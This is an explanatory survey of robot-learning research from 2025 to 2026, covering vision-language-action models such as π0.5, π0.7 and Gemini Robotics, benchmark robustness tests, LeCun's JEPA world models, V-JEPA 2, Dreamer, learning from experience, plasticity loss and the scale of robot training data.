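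Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a robot's success rate. If it succeeds in eight, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Partial credit also makes the scores higher than success rates. In a later test, the robot had to put four dishes in a sink, and it earned a point for picking up each dish and another for placing it. A robot that placed three dishes and dropped the fourth would score 7 out of 8, or 88%, without completing the task.

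π0's tests mostly took place in settings that its training data covered. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) took the next model, *π0.5*, to three real homes that were absent from its training. It first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movement for that step. The robots put dishes in the sink, objects in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials for each task. They succeeded consistently enough that the team called this the first learned system to do such long tasks in entirely new homes.

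The team also varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 and tested each version in mock homes it had not seen. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and with 104 the model did about as well as a version that had trained in the test homes. The homes and the particular objects were new to the model, but the tasks were all in the training data.

The robots still made odd mistakes, such as opening and closing a drawer several times while putting things away. They failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, and an arm could block the camera's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe.

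### Gemini Robotics

In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, a vision-language-action (VLA) model built on Gemini 2.0, its general-purpose model. A large network runs in a data centre, and a small one on the robot turns its output into movements, so the robot receives 50 actions a second despite the delay from the data centre.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics' ability to generalize with 85 tasks, most of which changed the wording of the instruction, the appearance of the scene or the movement required. The model outperformed the company's version of π0 on all three kinds of change. After further training on six long tasks, including folding an origami fox and packing a lunch box, it averaged 79% success on them. With at most 100 demonstrations per task, it also succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of eight shorter tasks. A second version, released in September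 2025, transferred some skills between robots with different bodies. Google DeepMind chose the tasks and ran all of these tests itself.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A robot trained only to copy people gets no direct information about which of its own behaviors cause failures. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) adds reinforcement learning. A second network uses the scene to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish the task, with a large penalty if it predicts failure.

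Suppose this network predicts 200 more steps, the robot carries out 25, and the prediction falls to 150. The robot has made 25 steps more progress than expected, so the program labels those actions as good. If the robot instead fumbles and the prediction rises to 220, it is 45 steps behind what was expected, and the actions are labelled bad. The policy then trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the label added to the instruction. When the robot is working, it always receives the "good" label, which makes it more likely to produce actions like the better ones in its experience.

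People can also take control during an attempt to correct the robot, and the program treats every correction as good. These corrections help with large mistakes but don't teach speed, because even an expert can't take over smoothly enough to show small improvements.

The test tasks were making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry, with a time limit of 200 seconds for a T-shirt or shorts and 500 for a button-up shirt. On the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Practice in the real world is therefore useful for improving a known skill. But each skill needed its own rounds of practice, so the result gives little evidence of how a robot could learn something new.

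### Combining known skills

Language models can combine skills they learned separately, for example by explaining a legal clause as a recipe. Robot models had shown little of this ability before *π0.7*, a 5-billion-parameter model that Ai, Amin and colleagues introduced in April 2026.

The model's training data combined good demonstrations, clumsy ones, failures, videos of people and recorded attempts by earlier models. Without labels, a network trained on this mixture would tend to copy the average, including the mistakes. So each robot recording came with labels for how long the task took, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake at that point. When the robot is working, the program sets these labels to quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. It can also give the model a picture, made by a separate image generator, of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

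π0.7 used the same weights for every task and roughly matched the versions of earlier models that Physical Intelligence had trained separately for tasks involving espresso, boxes and laundry. Performance fell when the team removed either the labels describing the quality of the training data or the earlier models' attempts. This suggests that bad data can be useful in training if it is labeled as bad.

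The evidence for combining skills comes from several different tests:

- **New rooms.** π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from training, and did much better than π0.5 and its successor.
- **Reversed habits.** In training, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The team asked for the opposite, and π0.7 complied far more often than earlier models, which tended to repeat what they had seen.
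- **A new body.** π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of long, heavy industrial arms that had no laundry in their training data. It did as well as experienced operators who were controlling those arms remotely for the first time.
- **A new appliance.** With step-by-step spoken guidance, it put a sweet potato into an air fryer.

The air fryer is the company's best-known example but also its weakest. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model failed at the task without guidance, and the team found only two related recordings in the training data. The person who guided it therefore did the planning, while the robot adapted movements it had learned elsewhere. Ai and colleagues say they can train the model on such coaching so that it later gives itself the instructions. That would make teaching much easier, but learning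 from coaching is different from working out how to use an air fryer unaided.

It is also hard to know how new any of these tasks were. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their training data is so varied that they can't easily measure the novelty of an instruction, a familiar problem with language models. Physical Intelligence's own description, *π0.7* (2026), claims only "the first signs of compositional generalization", which fits the evidence.

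### When the scene changes

Changes that a person would hardly notice can ruin a robot's performance. Much of the independent evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. Models are usually trained on about 50 demonstrations per task. By 2025, several vision-language-action models succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO trials.

LIBERO-Plus, which Fei, Wang and colleagues released in 2025, repeats the LIBERO tasks in about 10,000 variations, changing one thing at a time. π0 had scored about 94% on the original tasks.

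| What changed | π0's success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% |
| Lighting | 85% |
| Background | 81% |
| Object layout | 69% |
| Wording of the instruction | 59% |
| Camera position | 14% |
| Starting position of the arm | 6% |

Pictures from the web show objects in many kinds of light, so a model can learn from them to ignore shadows, but they don't show how to move a robot's arm when its camera is in a different place. Several other models had the same two weaknesses, though the drop in performance varied a lot, and a version of π0 that used tokens performed much better when the camera was moved.

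Fei and colleagues also found that some models hardly reacted to changed wording because they were ignoring the instruction altogether. A second benchmark from 2025, LIBERO-PRO, confirmed this with more drastic changes. It replaced the object the robot was meant to pick up with something irrelevant, or turned the instruction into nonsense, and the models often made the same movements as before. On the hardest combinations of changes, success rates fell from over 90% to zero.

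These results show that a high score on LIBERO can come from memorized movements. They are weaker evidence about models trained on varied data, because a network can fit a few dozen demonstrations from one camera without learning anything more general. π0.5's developers tested it for the same fault. In one test, the robot had to pick out one of five objects, and the requested one was always farther away than the rest, so a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly at most about a fifth of the time. π0.5 followed instructions much more often than π0, and it improved as the number of training locations grew.

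Independent trials on real robots are rarer. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a public version of π0 that Physical Intelligence had adapted to a common laboratory arm. Without further training, it succeeded in roughly 20% to 50% of attempts at simple tasks, and it sometimes stopped halfway. These results are much worse than the scores in the company's own tests, but the trials were also harder because the laboratory, camera positions and objects were all new to the model.

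More companies have since built such models. Alibaba's Qwen-VLA, from May 2026, is meant to work across many tasks and robot bodies. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), which cites Qwen-VLA, introduced another model in September. In October Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to outside developers, who can adapt them to their own robots. This should make independent testing easier.

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a survey from November 2026, ranks robots from level 0 (direct control by a person) to level 5 (full independence anywhere). It puts today's VLAs at level 3, meaning they don't need constant supervision but a person must be ready to help when the robot asks. The survey found no evidence of a robot working at level 4 for long periods without people, even within one broad area of work. It attributes this partly to models that carry out plans without checking them.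 That description is too strong for π0, which takes in new observations every half second, although this does not guarantee that a robot will notice it has failed and try something different.

### Does robot training help with anything else?

If embodied intelligence research is a practical route to general AI, and not only to better robots, then learning to control a robot should improve a model's other abilities. Most of the evidence so far is about whether abilities learned elsewhere improve robot control.

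Google trained PaLM-E, a 2023 model with up to 562 billion weights, on a mixture of web data and robot planning tasks. It planned for robots far better than versions trained on robot data alone, more than doubling the success rate in some comparisons. RT-2 extended this approach from planning to controlling robots' movements. Its largest version succeeded in 52% of trials in new conditions after further training on robot data alone, and in 63% when that training also kept the web data.

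The benefit of web data depends on what is new to the robot. Removing web data from π0.5's training made no statistically significant difference to its overall score on household tasks, but clearly hurt its performance with unfamiliar kinds of object. Removing data from other robots hurt performance in every test. Black and colleagues also found that web data helped π0.5 choose the next step. So pictures and text mainly help a robot recognise things and decide what to do with them, while skill at moving comes from robot data, including data from robots with different bodies.

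A better general model does not necessarily make a better robot. VLM4VLA, a comparison from January 2026, used the same method to turn a range of vision-language models into robot policies. Policies built on these models performed better than policies trained from scratch, but a model's general ability was a poor predictor of the robot's performance. Extra training on questions about physical scenes did not reliably improve that performance.

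The practical-route claim depends on how robot training affects a model's general abilities, and the first clear finding was that it can damage them. After training on images and robot tasks, the smallest PaLM-E, with 12 billion weights, lost 87% of its score on tests of generating language. The largest lost only 4%. Part of the damage probably came from the images, since most of the training mixture had nothing to do with robots. In 2025, ChatVLA reported that training on robot data alone left a network almost unable to answer questions about pictures. Adding a small amount of ordinary image-and-text data restored much of the ability, so the robot training had hidden the knowledge more than erased it.

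Engineers now protect the language model during robot training. In π0.7, the large network learns from web data and from actions written as tokens. The action expert can read the large network's internal state, but engineers block its corrections from changing that network. These precautions reduce the loss of language ability, but a model that only keeps its language ability has not benefited from having a body.

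Some evidence suggests that training on robot tasks improves performance on similar tasks. To test planning, Black and colleagues replaced the part of π0.5 that chooses the next step with GPT-4, which had much broader knowledge but no training on their robots. This version did worse than every other. π0.5 did better when it chose its own steps than when a human expert chose them, perhaps because it had learned which instructions its own movements could carry out. GPT-4 was already two years old and had to choose from a list of common steps, so a newer or less restricted model might do better. Xiaomi similarly reported in 2025 that training its MiMo-Embodied model on driving scenes improved its performance in household robotics, and vice versa. Both results concern physical tasks that resemble the training, and neither shows an improvement in other abilities, such as mathematics or understanding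 a story.

The experiments on RT-2 and the π models measured what the robots did, so they were not designed to find such an improvement. Robot data is also so scarce compared with text that a real benefit might be too small to notice. But the companies' choices support the same conclusion as the measurements. Google adapted Gemini to control robots, and Physical Intelligence started from Google's open models. In both cases, the model gained general ability from data collected without a robot before it was trained to control one.

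That order fits the practical-route claim only if general AI has to include physical work. If general AI is defined more narrowly as cognitive ability, a direct test would train one copy of a model on a large amount of robot experience and another copy on the same amount of ordinary video and text. The claim would gain support if the first copy then did better on problems that don't involve robots, starting with questions about physical causes that neither copy had seen before.

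## World models and learning from experience, 2022 to 2026

Google and Physical Intelligence built their robot models on networks that had learned from text and pictures on the web. Some prominent researchers expect general AI to come from neural networks but think predicting text is the wrong way to train them. Yann LeCun, whose networks read cheques for banks in the 1990s, wants machines to learn by predicting what will happen in the world. David Silver and Richard Sutton, both known for reinforcement learning, want them to learn from the results of their own actions.

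### LeCun's design

A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn to slow down for a bend. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, attributed the difference to a *world model*, a learned model that predicts how the world will change, often as a result of a given action. The teenager doesn't have to try taking a bend too fast because they already know roughly what happens to a heavy object that does.

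LeCun proposed a machine with six modules. Suppose someone asks a household robot to fetch a cup. The *configurator* prepares the other modules for this task, and the *perception* module estimates where everything is. The *actor* proposes several series of movements, and the *world model* predicts the situation each would produce. The *cost* module scores each predicted situation, with higher numbers for worse ones. Designers fix part of this cost in advance, much as evolution fixed pain and hunger, and a trainable part estimates future costs. *Short-term memory* stores the situations and their costs. The robot starts on the plan with the lowest predicted cost, looks again and repeats the cycle.

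Little of this was new, as LeCun acknowledged. Shakey's planner predicted the results of actions, and since the 1950s control engineers have used equations of motion to search for good actions. LeCun wanted a network to learn to make the predictions, mostly by watching. He pointed to infants, who learn in their first year that hidden objects still exist and that unsupported ones fall, long before they can do much themselves.

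On this view, a machine needs a body for only a small part of its learning, a claim that experiments can test.

### Why LeCun avoids predicting pixels

A language model can handle an uncertain future by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability, but no program can list every possible next frame of a video. As Dawid and LeCun explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a network that must predict a single frame therefore learns to output a blurry average of the likely ones. Much of the detail is also useless. For example, a driver doesn't need to know how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and nobody can predict it.

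LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An encoder turns what the machine has seen, *x*, into a list of numbers, s_x, known as a *representation*. Another encoder turns what comes next, *y*, into s_y. A third network, the *predictor*, tries to calculate s_y from s_x. LeCun calls the error the *energy*:

E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

D measures the distance between the two representations, and *z* stands for whatever *x* doesn't determine. For example, when a car approaches a fork in the road, one number in s_y could be −1 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right. The predictor can output −1 when z = 0 and 1 when z = 1, so one of the two predictions will be right whichever way the car goes. Without z, the predictor would tend to output the average of the two, which is the problem that flow matching solves for robot actions. The encoder can also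 leave out the trees beside the road, because s_y is easier to predict without them.

### Collapse

Because the encoder is free to leave things out, it could leave out everything. If it outputs 5 for every video, the predictor can output 5 too, and the error will always be zero. Researchers call this *collapse*. A model that predicts pixels cannot collapse this way, because its targets come from the camera.

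LeCun's remedy was to train the network so that the representation of *y* is easy to predict and both representations contain as much information as possible about their inputs. One method, VICReg, compares the representations of many inputs and penalizes the network if any number in the representation hardly varies across them, or if two numbers rise and fall together. An encoder that always outputs 5 would incur the first penalty. The amount of information *z* can hold must also be limited, because otherwise *z* could contain the whole answer for the predictor to copy. In the fork example, *z* has only two values.

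Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used a different method. Their team at Meta, which included LeCun, hid parts of each video and trained a network to predict the representation of the hidden parts by minimizing

‖P(Δ, E_θ(x)) − sg(E_θ̄(y))‖₁

Here *x* is the video with parts missing, *y* is the complete video, *E* is the encoder and *P* is the predictor. Δ is an input to the predictor that marks which parts are missing. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, so a prediction of (0.2, 0.9) for a target of (0.5, 0.8) has an error of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

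The encoder's weights are θ, and θ̄ is a running average of them, so the encoder that supplies the targets changes slowly. The stop-gradient operator, *sg*, treats the target as fixed during each update, so training can reduce the error only by changing the prediction.

This prevents collapse in practice but doesn't rule it out, since a constant output would still have zero error. In *LeJEPA* (2025), Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a more principled remedy, a penalty that pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction. A constant output has no spread, so it always incurs the penalty.

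V-JEPA 2 has no z either, so it makes a single prediction and cannot represent two different futures. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a version that can, but researchers have studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

### Choosing an action by imagining its result

A robot can plan with such a model once the predictor also takes actions as input. The program encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal. It then predicts where different sequences of actions would lead and chooses the one that ends nearest the goal. The robot carries out the first action in that sequence, and the program starts again with a new image.

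Imagine a gripper on a rail, with a representation of just two numbers: the position of the gripper and the position of a cup. The gripper is at 0 and the cup at −1, and the goal picture shows both at 2. At each step the gripper can stay where it is or move one place left or right, and it carries the cup once it has reached it. The program compares plans of four steps. Four of them are:

| Plan | Imagined result (gripper, cup) | Distance from the goal (2, 2) |
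|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, right | (4, −1) | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Right, right, right, left | (2, −1) | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Left, left, right, right | (0, 0) | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Left, right, right, right | (2, 2) | 0 |

The program chooses the last plan, moves the gripper one place left and looks again.

If it planned only one step ahead, it would move the gripper right, away from the cup, because moving right gives a distance of 4, staying gives 5 and moving left gives 6. But planning further ahead takes more computation. With three choices at each step, there are 81 plans of four steps and 59,049 plans of ten. The predictions also get worse, because each one builds on the last. A person can avoid both problems by supplying an intermediate picture that shows the gripper at the cup. Moving left then gives a distance of zero.

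In a real model's representation of an image, no single number stands for a cup. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 represents each image with 360,448 numbers, more than the 196,608 colour values in the image. Despite its length, the representation is abstract, because training favoured what is predictable.

### V-JEPA 2 on a real arm

Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, without any record of actions. They then froze it and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, including failed attempts. A policy trained by imitation would copy a failed grasp, but a world model can learn from it because the recording still shows what that movement does.

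The team tested the model on arms in two laboratories that were absent from its training. They compared it with Octo, a policy that had learned by imitation from more than a million recordings of various robots and then from the same collection of arm data. People gave both models their goals as pictures. The results are averages over ten trials in each laboratory:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
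| Move the gripper to a place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 15% / 0% | 65% / 25% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 15% / 70% | 75% / 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 15% / 10% | 80% / 65% |

V-JEPA 2 attempted each task twenty times, so the results have a wide margin of error. For example, it did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, even though picking up a cup requires grasping it.

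To choose each action, the program searched much as Google's grasping robots had in 2016, but it considered 800 movements in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds. The program looked only one action ahead, or about 13 centimetres at most. For picking and placing, people did the long-range planning by supplying three pictures, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final place.

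The model predicted only what a single movement would do, and even these predictions were sometimes rough. In one test, the movement with the lowest energy went in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have. Looking again after every action makes up for such errors. Like many vision-language-action models, the model was also sensitive to camera position, and the team had to try several positions before finding one that worked.

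V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data. The robot data was essential because no other training data connected the arm's movements to their results. But the small amount of it supports LeCun's view that a machine can learn a lot by watching, at least for moving cups and boxes on a table. A robot may need its body more for learning how its arm affects objects than for learning how objects behave.

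Learning from video also has limits. In a test on cooking videos, V-JEPA 2 predicted what each person would do one second later. The correct action was among its top five predictions about 40% of the time, compared with 28% for the previous best model, and its accuracy fell for predictions further ahead. Training a smaller version on 22 million videos and images instead of 2 million raised its average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one percentage point.

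### AMI Labs and later models

LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, in Paris. The company raised about a billion dollars in March 2026. LeCun said on a podcast that "world model" was becoming a buzzword, and that he meant something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). In talks, he has added "guardrail" costs to his design, so that the search also rejects plans that reach a good result by passing through unsafe situations.

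LeCun also considers large language models a dead end, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he made the weaker claim that "just scaling up" language models will not produce human-level AI. The word "just" makes that claim hard to refute, because developers now also train these models by reinforcement learning and connect them to tools. The stronger claim looks doubtful after a year in which systems descended from language models proved major theorems. LeCun could reply that mathematics is unlike kitchen work, where robots built on language models still make odd mistakes.

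JEPA research has since tried to address V-JEPA 2's weaknesses. *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales up the same method, using a frozen V-JEPA encoder and a picture of the goal. *JEPA Dots* (2026) uses language to guide the robot. *H-JEPA* (2026) aims to plan further ahead by learning to predict at several levels, as LeCun proposed in 2022. A higher level might predict the result of going to the kitchen, and a lower one the result of each step. H-JEPA's robot tasks include a simulated one in which an arm reaches past an obstacle.

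*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) identifies a more basic flaw in models that predict the representation of a single future image. A photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show the ball's speed or direction, so no encoder can recover its velocity from it. The paper confirms the flaw in published models and reduces it by representing position and motion separately, which also improves planning. V-JEPA 2's robot version encodes each image separately, so its goals cannot specify a speed. This limitation matters little for putting a cup down slowly, but a robot needs to predict velocity to catch or throw something.

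### Models that generate video

Other researchers train models to predict pixels, or compressed pictures that a program can turn back into pixels. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with one of these models, Nvidia's Cosmos, after training Cosmos on data from the same kind of arm. In the one laboratory where they tested both, Cosmos moved the gripper to its goal in 80% of trials, and each model grasped a box in 20%. Cosmos never picked up and placed an object, while V-JEPA 2 did so in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box.

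Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, so picking and placing one object took over an hour. It evaluated only a tenth as many possible movements as V-JEPA 2, so it was about 150 times slower per movement. Part of this gap comes from the size of Cosmos, which has 7 billion weights. V-JEPA 2's developers also adapted Cosmos themselves, in what they believed was the first attempt to control a robot with it. The comparison shows that planning with a large video generator was impractical in 2025, but it does not isolate the effect of predicting pixels.

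Google DeepMind's Genie models generate scenes that a person or program can move around in. The first, from 2024, learned from about 30,000 hours of platform-game video. The videos didn't record which buttons the players pressed, so the model inferred a small set of actions from the changes between frames. Genie 3, from August 2025, generates 24 frames a second and keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes.

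Brooks finds the idea of learning world models from video games "just wacky". A game already contains a model of its world, with geometry and a small physics engine that somebody wrote. Training a network to recover this model costs tens of millions of dollars, when one could read or license the source code. His objection is strong against anyone who expects to learn real physics from games, but it doesn't apply to models trained on video of real kitchens and streets, which have no source code. Researchers can also use games to develop a learning method cheaply before trying it on a robot.

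Dreamer is a series of world-model systems developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. According to *ARYA* (2026), the third version has an encoder, a network that predicts how the situation will change, a decoder that redraws the image, a reward predictor, and a policy with a network that judges it. Dreamer learns to redraw images, but it imagines experiences in compact internal states. It trains its policy on these imagined experiences, so it doesn't have to search through possible actions when the robot is working.

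Dreamer is best known for finding diamonds in the game Minecraft, but an earlier version worked on real robots. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu, Alejandro Escontrela, Hafner and colleagues put a four-legged robot on its back. With no simulator or demonstrations, it learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. After ten more minutes of practice, it could withstand pushes or quickly get back up. OpenAI's robot hand had needed thousands of years of simulated experience for a harder task. Dreamer is the best evidence that a world model can help a physical robot learn quickly, though a separate reward still has to define each task.

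Video generators have been more useful for testing real robots than for controlling them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind used its video model Veo to predict how well eight robot policies would perform, and checked the predictions in more than 1,600 real trials. Veo was good at predicting which policies would do better. In February 2026, the self-driving car company Waymo introduced a simulator, based on Genie 3, that can generate dangerous events its cars rarely meet.

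Some developers now combine a world model and a policy in one network. Runway, a company known for video generation, released Praxis-1 in November 2026. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), the model has 27 billion weights, predicts video and robot actions together, and is free for companies to use and adapt. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds a similar combination on representations instead of video. If such models do well, the choice between predicting pixels and predicting representations may matter less than LeCun expected.

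### Learning from consequences

V-JEPA 2 learned almost everything from recordings of people and robots. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human data limits what AI can learn, because it cannot contain discoveries that people have not yet made. They want most of an AI system's training data to come from its own actions, so that the data improves as the system does.

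"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) uses AlphaProof as its main example. AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton want future systems to differ from chatbots in four ways:

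- **Continuous experience.** The system learns over months or years, and doesn't start afresh with each conversation.
- **Actions in the world.** It acts and observes through software, sensors and machines as well as through conversation.
- **Rewards from results.** If it recommends a cake recipe, the reward depends on how the cake tasted, and not on an expert's opinion of the recipe.
- **Its own ways of thinking.** It can plan with a world model and need not reason in human language.

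They defend the last two with a historical argument. A machine trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People moved beyond such ideas by doing experiments, and a machine that never tests what it learned from people would repeat their errors.

Silver and Sutton's agents need not be robots. They include a health adviser connected to a watch and a tutor that learns from exam results. Their essay supports Ma and Narayanan's conclusion that an intelligent system's actions must have consequences for it, but that it does not necessarily need a body.

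Real consequences can be slow to arrive, however. A proof checker may return a result in seconds, but a tutor has to wait for the exam. If a million students each took four exams a year, it would take 25 years to collect 100 million results. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent can use a world model to predict consequences and plan without waiting for them. That should help, but training and correcting the model still requires enough real results.

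Simple rewards can also lead to results the user didn't want. An agent rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate might recommend a drug when the user wanted to get fit. Silver and Sutton suggest a network that combines many measurements into a reward and adjusts their weights when users say they are dissatisfied. This would again rely on human judgement, but people would now be judging results they had experienced.

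Silver and Sutton were too pessimistic about existing methods. They wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", yet language-model training has kept improving since then. But the advances in mathematics and software also fit their proposal, because developers increasingly train language models on problems where a program can check the result. This kind of experience has worked well alongside pre-training.

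### Networks that stop being able to learn

Today's networks have difficulty learning continuously from experience. Engineers normally train a network once, freeze its weights and then deploy it. Brooks points out that a language model's only updatable memory is the text in its context window. He thinks that to learn continuously, a model would need a separate memory of events and probably continuous changes to the model itself.

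If engineers simply continue training a network, it may forget old skills as it learns new ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. It may also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this *loss of plasticity* in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024).

In one experiment, a network was trained on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. With one common setting, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with only one layer of weights. A network that had kept its ability to learn would have done about as well on late tasks as on early ones. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep walking while the friction of the floor changed from time to time. A standard reinforcement learning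 method did well at first and then got steadily worse.

This happens partly because some units stop responding to any input and others come to duplicate one another. A new network's small random weights give it many different units to build on, but long training reduces this variety.

The team's remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps replacing a few of the least useful units. It measures a unit's usefulness by how strongly the unit responds and how large its outgoing weights are. Each replacement starts with random incoming weights and with outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb the network at first. If a layer has 1,000 mature units and the program replaces one in 10,000 at each step, it replaces one unit every ten steps. With this method, the network kept learning through thousands of tasks. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, it also kept the simulated robot walking.

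In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024), Mohamed Elsayed, Gautham Vasan and Rupam Mahmood trained deep networks on each moment of experience once, as it arrived, without storing it. Earlier attempts to do this had often failed. The new methods matched standard ones on many simulated control tasks and games, and they suit robots with little onboard memory.

*Self-Adapting Language Models*, a 2025 paper from MIT, describes a model that wrote its own study notes on a passage and trained on them. When the model answered questions about the passage without seeing it again, its score rose from about a third to just under half. But after a series of such updates, it began to forget the earlier passages.

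These methods still leave a gap between learning continually in an experiment and learning continually on the job. Physical Intelligence's robots, for example, practise a task in rounds, and engineers retrain the policy between rounds. A robot that updated its own weights all day could adapt to a new kitchen, but it could also learn a bad habit that nobody had tested for.

### New kinds of artificial neuron

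Another response is to replace the units in neural networks. Brooks calls today's units extraordinarily primitive given what neuroscience has learned about real neurons since 1960. He adds that training the largest language models costs billions of dollars and that their weights take up too much memory for a phone or a robot, which gives researchers another reason to look for alternatives. He predicts that researchers will develop several promising replacements but that no clear winner will emerge by 2036.

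One candidate is the *liquid* network, in which how quickly a unit responds depends on its input. In 2023, Makram Chahine, Ramin Hasani and colleagues trained small liquid networks by imitation to fly a drone towards a target in a forest. They reported that these networks coped better than several standard ones when the surroundings changed. Another candidate is the *Kolmogorov–Arnold network*, from 2024, which learns a curve for each connection where an ordinary network learns a single weight. These networks attracted great interest, but a comparison later that year found that they beat ordinary networks of similar size only at fitting mathematical formulas, and did worse on images, text and sound.

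Part of Brooks's prediction is easy to satisfy, because almost any published design could count as a candidate. The rest is riskier, since a single decisive success before 2036 would refute it. For now the old units have a large advantage, because chips, software and training methods all suit them. The networks made from them are also still improving, so a replacement would have to outperform better networks than today's.

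## The shortage of robot data and the missing sense of touch

Any neural network needs data to learn from, whatever kind of units it uses. OpenAI gave up robotics in 2020 partly because it lacked data, and many roboticists still blame a lack of data for slow progress. Brooks thinks more of the usual data won't solve the problem, because that data leaves out touch.

### The 100,000-year estimate

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known measure of the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything a large vision-language model learns from. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings.

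Goldberg credits the conversion to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't show the working, but text alone is enough to reproduce it. The largest language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*. Suppose the figure is 20 trillion, and a token is about three-quarters of a word. That makes 15 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would read

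250 × 60 × 24 × 365 = 131.4 million words a year

and would finish after

15 trillion ÷ 131.4 million ≈ 114,000 years.

This calculation is weak because it treats an hour of reading and an hour of robot recording as equal. A reader takes in about four words a second, while a two-armed robot may produce 700 numbers a second as well as video. The robot data is much richer by that count, but most of it is repetition, because each moment looks much like the one before. *Physical AI* notes that much of a robot dataset therefore behaves like repeated data, and that even for language models, the gain from repeating a text falls quickly after about four passes. Nobody knows how many words a second of robot video is worth, so the real gap could be far larger or smaller than 100,000 years.

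The answer also depends on which language model is used as the target. GPT-3, which in 2020 could already learn many new language tasks from a few examples, was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The same arithmetic gives about 1,700 years for that target.

### What a fleet could record

A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. If 10,000 robots each recorded 8 hours a day for 300 days a year, they would produce 24 million hours a year and need about 36 years to reach that total. A million robots would need about four and a half months. The 10,000 robots would match GPT-3's 1,700 years, or 15 million hours, in less than eight months.

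This assumes that every hour of data is equally useful for training, but 10,000 robots folding towels in similar laundries would mostly record the same thing. It also assumes that the robots already have work they can do, or that 10,000 people are available to steer them.

Goldberg's figure for the largest dataset was soon out of date. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a collection of 270,000 hours, or about 31 years. By April 2026 the start-up had more than half a million hours, or 57 years. It was adding about 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 876 million hours would still take about 1,700 years. The recordings came from people using wearable devices, so they help only if a robot can learn from a person's movements.

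### What more data buys

Scaling laws are a better guide than a comparison with text because they measure how much robots gain from more data. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) recorded people using a handheld gripper with a camera to pour water and place a computer mouse on its pad. They made the recordings in up to 32 places, each with a different bottle or mouse, then tested robots in eight new places with new objects of the same kind.

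Testers awarded points for each step. The shortfall from a perfect score, *Y*, fell with the number of training places, *X*, according to a power law:

Y = βX^α

Here β and α are constants fitted to the results, and α is negative. With 32 places, the robot scored about 0.93 on the mouse task, and the formula predicts that it would need 1,191 places to score 0.99. Having 37 times as many places would therefore cut the shortfall from a perfect score to about a seventh, which makes α roughly −0.5. At that rate, quadrupling the number of places would halve the shortfall. Google's grasping robots improved at about the same rate with more attempts in 2016.

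About 50 demonstrations per place were enough, and collecting more in the same places soon stopped helping. Using this method, four people spent one afternoon collecting data for two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The robots succeeded in about 90% of trials in new places.

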